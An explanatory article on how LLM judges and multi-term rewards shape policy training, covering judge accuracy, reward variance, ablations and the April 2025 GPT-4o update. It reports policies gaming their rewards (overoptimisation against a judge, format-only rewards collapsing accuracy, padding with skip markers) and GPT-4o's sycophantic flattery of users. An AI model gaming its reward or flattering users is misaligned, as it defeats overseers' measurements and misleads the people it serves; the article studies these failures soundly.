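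The non-reasoning judges learned to output the verdict through supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the right verdict regardless of the quality of their reasoning. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the non-reasoning judge did.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies with online DPO, dropping a pair of stories if the judge's verdicts in the two orders cancelled out. The gold evaluator compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The table gives the lead of the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge, comparing each run at its highest rating.

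| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the non-reasoning judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate, non-reasoning judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. Each policy was trained only once, so they do not show how much the results would vary across training runs.

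The policies trained with reasoning judges also dropped further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. One 4-billion-parameter policy showed the usual pattern of overoptimisation between steps 320 and 460, when its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Higher accuracy did not always help between versions of the same judge either. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy. This comparison used fewer prompts than the main experiment and no repeated runs, so chance could explain the difference. The result is still a reason to try earlier versions of a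 judge before choosing the most accurate one.

Other ways of strengthening the judge did improve the policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, non-reasoning judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1,507 and 1,451. In a separate set of ratings, training a non-reasoning judge on the gold labels raised its policy's peak from 476 to 961. The argument therefore held fairly well when developers made the judge larger or trained it for the task, and failed mainly when they switched to a reasoning judge trained with GRPO.

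### Doubts about the gold ratings

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning itself was the problem. The gold evaluator may also have favoured policies trained with the non-reasoning judges, which did better. Like those judges, it was a non-reasoning Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. If this method gives models similar preferences on unfamiliar stories, those policies would score well partly because their judges resembled the evaluator.

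Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On 40 prompts per setting, it compared the stories from each side that the gold evaluator had rated best.

| Judge size, with a 4B policy | Win rate implied by the gold ratings | Wins according to the second judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68% | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29% to 58% |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) | 47% to 76% |

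Overall, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show that either side was better. In both settings, though, the win rate implied by the gold ratings lies outside the second judge's interval, so the second judge's choices show a smaller advantage than the gold ratings do, or none. Part of this gap may be due to the second judge being poor at telling the stories apart, since random choices would pull the result towards 50%. The second judge was also another non-reasoning Qwen3 model, so human readers would provide a more independent check.

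A policy could earn high gold ratings with repetitive writing. When both the policy and the non-reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A developer who wanted a creative model would probably consider this a failure, even if someone who read only one story might not mind.

### Errors on the policy's own responses

An accuracy figure counts mistakes without showing where they occur, and in training their location matters. Raychev and colleagues illustrate this with the DPO loss. Let Δ be the amount by which the policy favours the better response over the worse one, measured on the log scale and relative to the starting model. If the judge labels the pair correctly, the loss is −log σ(βΔ). If it reverses the label, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). The difference between the two gradients is

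∇(loss with the wrong label) − ∇(loss with the right label) = β∇Δ

The harm from a mistake therefore depends on ∇Δ, the parameter change that would make the policy favour the better response more strongly. Mistakes add up when they concern the same feature and partly cancel out when they push the parameters in different directions.

Suppose two judges label the same 100 pairs of stories, and in 20 of them one story ends with the hero waking from a dream. The gold evaluator always prefers the other ending. Judge A makes mistakes at random in 20% of pairs, so it chooses the dream ending in about 4 of those 20. Judge B chooses the dream ending in 15 of them and makes no other mistakes. Judge B is more accurate (85% versus 80%), but it trains the policy to write dream endings.

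A fixed test may not contain the pairs that reveal such a weakness. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback and Pythia-2.8B, the small model that they later used as the policy. ArmoRM supplied the labels and served as the gold evaluator.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
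|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested these reward models only on UltraFeedback would choose the one that was least accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Whitehouse and colleagues similarly found that further training helped a mathematics judge only when the training used the policy's own responses. A developer can avoid part of the problem by measuring accuracy on responses sampled from the starting policy, though the policy's responses will change during training.

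### Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

Two judges can choose the same response for different reasons, and an accuracy test will score them the same. Lai and colleagues describe a user who is upset after freezing during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge may choose the sympathetic response because of its bullet points. That choice is correct for this pair, but a policy could exploit the judge by adding bullet points to a cold response.

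To measure the problem, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct choice, using human comments where they existed. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same deciding factors. They compared RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for judging, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
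| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in the same way with two almost equally accurate judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, programming and general chat. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

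Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can increase its accuracy without improving its reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their Qwen3-8B judge gained 6.5 points of accuracy on RewardBench 2, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6.

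Judges that were also trained to match the reference explanations produced better policies. The policies' average scores were 59.7 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 61.7 with the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 when the judges were trained on verdicts alone. The explanations came from Gemini, a much stronger model, so some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge as well as from the requirement to give sound reasons. A judge can also give a valid reason that differs from Gemini's, or write an explanation that does not reflect what determined its verdict.

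### Reward variance

Even a grader that ranks every response correctly can be a poor source of gradients. Razin and colleagues explain this using reward variance, which measures how far apart the grader's scores are for the responses that the policy is likely to write:

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two responses sampled independently from the policy for the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while variance depends on the size of the gap between the two scores.

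Suppose a policy writes a good response and a bad one equally often. One grader scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both graders are 100% accurate, but the variance of the reward is 0.16 with the first and 0.0001 with the second. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. The first grader's variance is 1,600 times the second's, so the bound is about 12 times as high with the second grader.

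Razin and colleagues put the graders on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by 10 would also increase the variance. They then trained Pythia-2.8B with the five reward models, with ArmoRM itself, and with a version of ArmoRM that kept the same rankings but squeezed the scores together. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate by definition, but the policy's true reward rose much more slowly with it than with several less accurate reward models. For the first few passes through the data, an imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's original scores did.

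After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because it is partly due to an accurate grader that was deliberately included with its scores squeezed into a narrow range. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance affects how quickly the policy changes, but whether those changes are improvements depends on accuracy. When training continued for long enough with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

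The best reward model can also change with the policy, because a reward model may clearly separate one policy's responses but give almost equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, and none was best for all of them. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

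How much variance matters depends on the training algorithm. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which keeps the size of the gap between scores. GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so the two graders in the example would have the same effect. DPO ignores the size of the gap, so low variance in this sense cannot directly explain why reasoning judges did worse in the creative writing experiment. In best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice.

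### Ties and the form of the verdict

GRPO can enlarge a small difference between scores, but it cannot distinguish between responses that the grader scored equally. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which six of eight responses earn a reward of 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns nothing, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs (53.6%) are tied. The average reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. GRPO gives each of the six tied responses an advantage of 0.47, while the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but not which of the six is best.

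Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer scores would help. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, with Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The judge gave each rubric criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the trained policies on two tests per subject.

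Ratings produced the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons were independent, ratings would do at least this well 23% of the time. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings won seven of eight comparisons. That result is less likely to be chance, although most of the differences were small.

Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. With gpt-oss-20b, they were less accurate in all four settings, even though they usually trained the better policy. But Zhang and colleagues measured the two kinds of accuracy differently. A true-or-false verdict counted as fully correct if it matched the majority verdict of three stronger models, while a rating lost 10% of full credit for each point it differed from their average rating. A rating of 8 where the average was 9 would count as 90% correct, even though both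 indicate a good response. The ratings' lower accuracy may reflect this stricter measure rather than worse judgment.

Their other tests suggest that ties matter less than this example implies. When gpt-oss-20b gave its verdicts without written explanations, the share of tied pairs for one medical policy rose from 34.8% to 69.4%. The share of groups in which all eight rewards were identical, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. Yet the policy's scores barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 on one test and from 0.321 to 0.323 on the other. The order of the judge's output sometimes had a larger effect. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best average in 12 of 16 settings, often without reducing ties.

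Using a stronger judge improved the policy more reliably than changing the judgment format. Replacing Qwen2.5-3B with gpt-oss-20b raised the policy's score in 15 of 16 matched comparisons, in which both judges gave either ratings or true-or-false verdicts. Some of this advantage could come from shared preferences, because gpt-oss-20b belongs to the same model family as the final evaluator.

Comparing responses directly is another way to avoid ties. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could score responses with any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and about 67% of pairs tied. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking GPT-5 to choose between the two responses reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The share of the possible improvement that GPT-5 captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflated the results, and Landesberg did not train a policy. Still,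 the test shows that GPT-5 could detect many differences that did not appear in its separate scores.

### Benchmark scores and training results

If a reward model's accuracy were a good guide to how well it trains a policy, ranking reward models by benchmark score would give an order similar to ranking the policies trained with them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the two rankings for three tests of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

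| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark did better than the older ones, but its correlations are still weak. The values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

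General benchmarks also struggle to predict which strong reward model will train the best policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with eight reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. After PPO, the policies' average scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. They conclude that developers should also consider how well the reward model matches the policy. The eight models were all strong and well matched, so a benchmark may still be able to identify a bad reward model.

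Lai and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which required both the verdict and its reasons to be correct, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which was accurate even though the policy trained with it collapsed. Among the other six judges, the published averages give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still helps, but it may be most useful for detecting the occasional judge that looks accurate and fails badly in training.

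### Why two experiments on reasoning judges disagree

The creative writing result seems to contradict *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the Meta and Yale study in which policies trained with reasoning judges received much higher gold scores. A difference in the judges' training may explain much of the conflict. In the Meta and Yale study, reasoning judges succeeded only if they had first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Judges trained with reinforcement learning alone failed, and Raychev and colleagues trained theirs that way.

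Reasoning may therefore help in training only when the judge learns how to reason about quality, which rewarding correct verdicts may not teach. The results of Lai and colleagues are consistent with this hypothesis, since training on verdicts alone made one judge more accurate while its reasons got worse. A comparison in the Meta and Yale study is also consistent with it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had imitated the evaluator agreed with the evaluator less closely on fixed responses than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics did, but it trained policies with higher final gold scores.

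No experiment has tested the hypothesis directly. It explains why reasoning judges lost their advantage in the creative writing experiment, but not why they did worse than non-reasoning judges. The experiments also differed in task and training algorithm.

The judges that did best in each study may have done so because they resembled its evaluator. In the Meta and Yale study, the evaluator reasoned, and the best judges had copied its reasoning. In the creative writing study, the evaluator gave its verdict immediately, and the best judges had learned to do the same. If resemblance is the reason, neither result shows which kind of judge trains a model that people would prefer. The invented rules in one study and the repeated opening lines in the other make this explanation hard to dismiss. Lai and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, the Meta and Yale evaluator, gave unsound reasons for 37.9%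 of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, so a judge that imitates its reasoning may copy bad reasons too.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the creative writing experiment with a reasoning evaluator. They would train some reasoning judges on the evaluator's explanations and others only on its verdicts, use each judge to train a policy, and have people compare the policies' stories. If training on explanations makes a judge a better training signal, readers should prefer the stories from policies trained with those judges. If the judges' resemblance to the evaluator is responsible, the evaluator would rate those stories higher but readers would not.

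## What removing one reward term does to the others

The experiments on reasoning judges replaced one whole grader with another. Many developers instead add up several scores, each for a different quality, and can then change one at a time. The reward becomes a weighted sum of reward terms:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each r is the score for one quality, such as helpfulness, safety, format or length, and each w is the weight the developer gives that score.

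In a reward ablation, researchers retrain the policy with one reward term removed and everything else unchanged to find out what that term contributes. The new policy reflects both the loss of that term and the resulting change in how the other terms act. Even so, if the new policy writes less safely, researchers usually conclude that the missing term had kept the original policy safe.

### An example with four responses

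Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt. One grader scores their helpfulness from 0 to 1, another gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one, and both terms have a weight of 1. The table shows the GRPO advantages with and without the safety term.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Advantage with both terms | Advantage without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.32 | 1.30 |
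| B | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.38 | −0.56 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.32 | −1.30 |

With both terms, the average total reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so A's advantage is (0.9 − 1.05)/0.47 = −0.32. Training makes this helpful but unsafe response less likely and the safe but unhelpful D more likely. Without the safety term, training reinforces A most and discourages D most.

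The missing safety scores explain only part of this change. A and C are both unsafe, so the safety term never separated them, yet the gap between their advantages grows from 1.06 to 1.86. Removing safety reduced the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.27, and dividing by a smaller number makes every difference in helpfulness count for more. In GRPO, the effective weight of a term is

wₖ / (standard deviation of R within the group)

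The effective weight of helpfulness therefore rises by a factor of about 1.75, although the weight the developer set is unchanged. The helpfulness reward also becomes about 1.75 times as strong relative to the KL penalty. An experimenter could separate the effect of the missing safety scores from that of the smaller divisor by removing the scores but still dividing by 0.47. A would then get 0.74 and D −0.74, so the missing scores cause the change of sign, and the smaller divisor raises A from 0.74 to 1.30.

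The effect is different under other training methods. The plain objective doesn't rescale the scores, so removing the safety term doesn't change how strongly helpfulness affects training. But if the weights were 0.5 each and the developer raises the helpfulness weight to 1, that has the same effect as halving β. Under DPO, the preference would reverse in three of the six possible pairs. Best-of-4 selection would return A instead of B.

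Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence. One way to measure a term's influence is its share of the variance in the total:

share of term k = wₖ · Cov(rₖ, R) / Var(R)

The covariance is positive when responses that score higher on the term also tend to have higher totals. The shares of all the terms add up to 100%. In this group, safety has a share of 90% and helpfulness 10%, mainly because the safety scores are much further apart.

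A developer can also lose most of a term's effect by lowering its weight. If the weight on safety falls from 1 to 0.5, A's advantage rises from −0.32 to 0.34. The sign changes at a weight of 0.7, and a developer choosing weights by hand would see nothing special about that value.

### Relevance against completeness

An early ablation of this kind appeared in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Its method, Fine-Grained RLHF, used PPO to train a policy to write long answers to questions, with three reward models that scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Wu and colleagues then repeated the training with one reward model removed at a time.

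The relevance model favoured short answers and the completeness model favoured long ones, so during training each limited the other's effect on length. The relevance score discouraged irrelevant sentences and also stopped the completeness score from making answers ever longer. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance to train policies that wrote shorter or longer answers.

### A rule that counts images

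More recent work shows how much can depend on a term with a small weight. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-I*, trained Qwen3-4B to write documents that mix text and images. The policy writes the text and inserts requests to other programs, which search for a picture, generate one, edit one or draw a chart. Its reward had three terms:

- A rule, with a weight of 0.2, checked the number of images. If the prompt called for three, two images earned 0.67 and five earned 0.4.
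- A language-model judge, with a weight of 0.5, scored the writing and the image requests.
- A judge that can read images, with a weight of 0.3, scored the pictures and how well they fitted the text and the task.

The team then retrained the policy, leaving out one reward term each time, and scored the results on OpenING, a public benchmark for this kind of document. The table gives the overall score and five of its seven parts.

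| Reward | Overall | Completeness | Quality | Richness | Correctness | Fit between images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 6.24 | 6.26 | 6.88 | 5.55 | 6.09 | 5.11 |
| All three terms | 8.18 | 8.63 | 8.03 | 7.54 | 8.03 | 7.87 |
| Without the rule | 4.76 | 4.22 | 6.55 | 3.93 | 4.55 | 2.34 |
| Without the writing judge | 7.85 | 8.29 | 7.77 | 7.23 | 7.69 | 7.44 |
| Without the image judge | 7.76 | 8.17 | 7.66 | 7.20 | 7.60 | 7.39 |

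Without the rule, the policy ended up worse than before training because it stopped producing images. The separate scores are consistent with this, since the fit between images and text fell by 5.53 points compared with the full reward, while general quality fell by only 1.48. Both judges were still part of the reward, so the policy must have scored well enough with them without images. The same team had seen GPT-4o make a similar mistake as an evaluator, giving good scores to documents that described an image in words instead of including one.

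The rule had the smallest weight and the largest effect, while the writing judge had the largest weight and the smallest effect. Part of the reason is that the rule's score also multiplied the image judge's score:

R = 0.2 · rule + 0.5 · writing + 0.3 · rule · images

A document without the images its prompt required scores 0 on the rule, so it loses both the 0.2 for following the rule and the 0.3 for good pictures, and can earn at most 0.5. Removing the rule therefore removed both the 0.2 reward and a condition on the picture reward. A run that dropped the 0.2 but kept the condition would show which mattered more, but the paper reports only the effect of removing both.

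Removing either judge lowered all seven parts of the score by similar amounts, between 0.26 and 0.48 points. Losing the image judge therefore affected the other parts about as much as the images. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two judges' abilities overlap, which would let each make up for much of the other's absence. If so, these small losses don't show that judges are unimportant. A policy trained with the rule alone might do far worse, but the team did not test one.

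### The rewriting policy with the highest pass rate

Ablations can also show that the score a developer watches most closely predicts the result poorly. Fine-tuning a model on expert solutions to mathematics problems often makes it worse at other subjects, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this forgetting, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained a policy to rewrite the solutions before fine-tuning, in a form closer to what the model would have written itself.

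The rewriting policy's reward had three terms. The task check gave 1 if the final answer was correct and DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning as sound. A naturalness term measured the probability the original model assigned to the rewrite given only the question. A diversity term favoured rewrites that differed in meaning from others for the same problem. A rewrite that failed the task check received nothing from the other two terms.

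The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the rewritten solutions, using the original solution wherever a rewrite failed the check, and tested the model on mathematics and general subjects.

| Training data | Rewrites that passed the check | Mathematics | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| Original solutions | – | 21.81 | 37.26 |
| Rewrites, all three terms | 74.96% | 21.12 | 43.17 |
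| Rewrites, no naturalness term | 74.58% | 20.73 | 39.37 |
| Rewrites, no diversity term | 75.34% | 20.18 | 40.93 |
| Rewrites, task check only | 78.25% | 20.07 | 39.23 |

The policy trained on the task check alone produced the most passing rewrites, but the model trained on those rewrites did worst on both tests. A developer who compared the four rewriting policies by pass rate would have chosen this one. The check measures whether a rewrite is correct, but a correct rewrite can still be in a style that makes the model forget other things.

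This model's general score is the worst, but it is only 0.14 points below that of the model trained without the naturalness term. The paper reports repeated runs of its main methods, with standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points on most individual tests, but it reports no repeated runs for the ablations. The 3.8-point loss from removing naturalness is large relative to those errors, so it looks real. The mathematics differences are less certain. Removing diversity lowered the mathematics score by 0.94 points, and more than half of that comes from one question on AMC23, a test with only 40 problems.

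The table also shows how the two extra terms work together, since it covers both, each alone, and neither. Adding naturalness to the task check alone raised the general score by 1.70 points, and adding diversity raised it by 0.14. Adding both raised it by 3.94, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. One possible reason is that a policy rewarded for naturalness but not diversity settles on a few typical phrasings, which the diversity term prevents.

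Because the terms interact, it is also misleading to read the ablation the usual way, by treating the loss from removing each term as its share of the total improvement. Removing naturalness alone lowered the score by 3.80 points and removing diversity alone lowered it by 2.24, a sum of 6.04, but removing both lowered it by only 3.94.

How the terms were combined also mattered. In another run, Wang and colleagues kept all three terms but let rewrites that failed the task check still earn the naturalness and diversity rewards, so the policy could earn reward for a wrong solution that sounded natural. The pass rate fell to 71.58% and the mathematics score to 19.52, below the result with the task check alone. The general score barely changed, at 42.96.

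### Format without accuracy

A very small 2026 experiment illustrates what happens when a reward leaves out the main task. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 school math problems from GSM8K and asked it to put each final answer inside tags. One run rewarded only the correct format, another only the correct answer, and a third a weighted sum of both.

| Reward | Correct format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
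|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The policy trained only on the format reward reached a perfect reward but lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Its accuracy fell to 0.060 within 20 steps. No term in the reward penalized wrong arithmetic. Once nearly every response had the right format, most rewards were tied, and the policy had no training signal to recover its accuracy.

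Accuracy-only training damaged format in turn, though less seriously. The weighted sum kept almost all of the accuracy gain and most of the format gain, so the two terms hardly conflicted here, and each mainly preserved the quality it rewarded. The experiment used a tiny model and one run per reward, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is hard to attribute to chance.

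The same experiment shows that removing a reward term doesn't always remove the incentive it provided. A further run had no format term and rewarded only correct answers inside the tags, so the policy still needed the format to earn any reward. The score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but better formatting alone would have produced about two-thirds of that increase, without any improvement in mathematics. The share of responses with the correct format rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while the share of tagged responses that were correct rose only from about 24% to 30%.

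### Adding terms one at a time

Some researchers start with a simple reward and add terms until the policy behaves well. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. They wanted it to replace predictable steps with a short skip marker. A correct answer earned 2 points, and skipping a large enough share of the steps earned up to 1 more. They later added a 1-point penalty for using too many markers and another for writing too much.

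| Reward terms | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | Math500 accuracy | Math500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.54% | 296 | 88.17% | 3,704 |
| Correctness and share skipped | 75.93% | 557 | 51.00% | 4,083 |
| The same, with a limit on markers | 78.70% | 458 | 85.00% | 2,694 |
| The same, with a limit on length | 79.15% | 168 | 85.00% | 2,439 |

With the first two terms, accuracy on Math500, a harder mathematics test, fell by 37 points, and the responses got longer. The team attributes this to the policy filling its reasoning with skip markers. A policy can raise the share of skipped steps by leaving out real steps or by inserting more markers. If it skips 5 of 10 steps and then adds 40 markers, the share rises from 50% to 90% without saving any more work.

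The policy could score higher by giving up accuracy to skip more, even though correctness was worth twice as much as skipping. At 88.17% accuracy and no skipping bonus, a policy would average 1.76 points per problem. At 51% accuracy and the full bonus, it would average 2.02. These figures use test accuracy as a stand-in for accuracy during training, but they show why a larger weight on correctness didn't guarantee that the policy would stay accurate. That also depends on how much accuracy the policy loses for each additional point it gains from skipping.

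The limit on markers restored most of the accuracy. All the trained policies had the same earlier fine-tuning on shortened solutions, so the difference between 51% and 85% is good evidence of this term's effect. The limit on length then saved tokens without lowering accuracy on either test.

Li and colleagues built up their reward in one order rather than removing terms one at a time. They never tested the final reward without the bonus for skipping, so their results don't show that the bonus was still needed. A reward for correctness and a limit on length might have produced equally short answers without the bonus, which caused the trouble.

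### Weights, repeated runs and ways of combining scores

An ablation tests a term at one weight. If brevity scores replaced the safety scores in the first example, and the more helpful responses were also longer, A to D could score 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 for brevity.

| Weight on brevity | Totals for A, B, C and D | Effect under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | Favours the more helpful responses |
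| 1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.75, 0.65 | The same advantages as with a weight of 0 |
| 2 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | No advantages, so nothing to learn |
| 3 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.45, 1.55 | Favours the shorter responses |

At a weight of 1, the brevity term narrows the gaps between the totals, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens them by the same factor, so removing the term would seem to have no effect. At a weight of 3, the same term would reverse the ranking. Real scores are rarely so exactly opposed, but a term that seems to have no effect at one weight can still have a large effect at another.

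Developers usually choose weights that work well for the full set of reward terms, and an ablation keeps those weights after removing one term. A poor result therefore shows that the term was necessary with those weights, but the remaining terms might work much better if reweighted.

With five reward terms, removing one at a time takes 6 runs, including the baseline with all five, while testing every combination takes 32. Repeating each combination with three random seeds would take 96 runs, before trying any new weights. Few groups can do that many runs with a large policy, which helps explain why most ablations report a single run for each missing term. Small differences between such runs are weak evidence of a term's effect.

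How developers combine scores can have a larger effect than many ablations, even with every reward term in place. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) compares four ways of turning each question's rubric into a reward when training Qwen3-14B on questions about heart problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test questions |
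|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 36.2% |
| Sum of separate verdicts with fixed weights | 39.6% |
| One overall score from the judge | 41.2% |
| Hybrid formula | 49.8% |
| Formula that also accounts for the number of criteria | 50.2% |

The last two formulas are meant to give partial credit and keep the rewards within a group distinct. They gained about 10 points over the fixed weights without adding or removing any criteria. In an ablation, a difference that large would usually count as strong evidence that a term mattered.

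The reasons for the gain are less certain. The team argues that a bonus for longer rubrics makes the policy learn more from difficult prompts. But every response to a prompt is scored with the same rubric, so if the bonus only multiplies those scores by the same number, GRPO cancels it. The spacing of partial scores within each group is a more likely cause. Some of the gain may also reflect the preferences of gpt-oss-120b, which judged the responses in both training and testing.

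A practising clinician reviewed 56 responses from the best policy and scored each of seven qualities from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.05 for communication with the patient to 2.64 for awareness of context, and the most common fault was failing to ask for missing information. The clinician rated only one response unsafe overall, but judged that 8 of the 56 could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. An accuracy of 50.2% doesn't measure any of these things. Ahmadi and colleagues did not give the clinician responses from the other three policies, so the review can't show which qualities each formula improved or damaged.

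### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of a combined reward occurred in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

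The update added a reward term based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI kept the restraining term, and by its own account the damage came from what it added.

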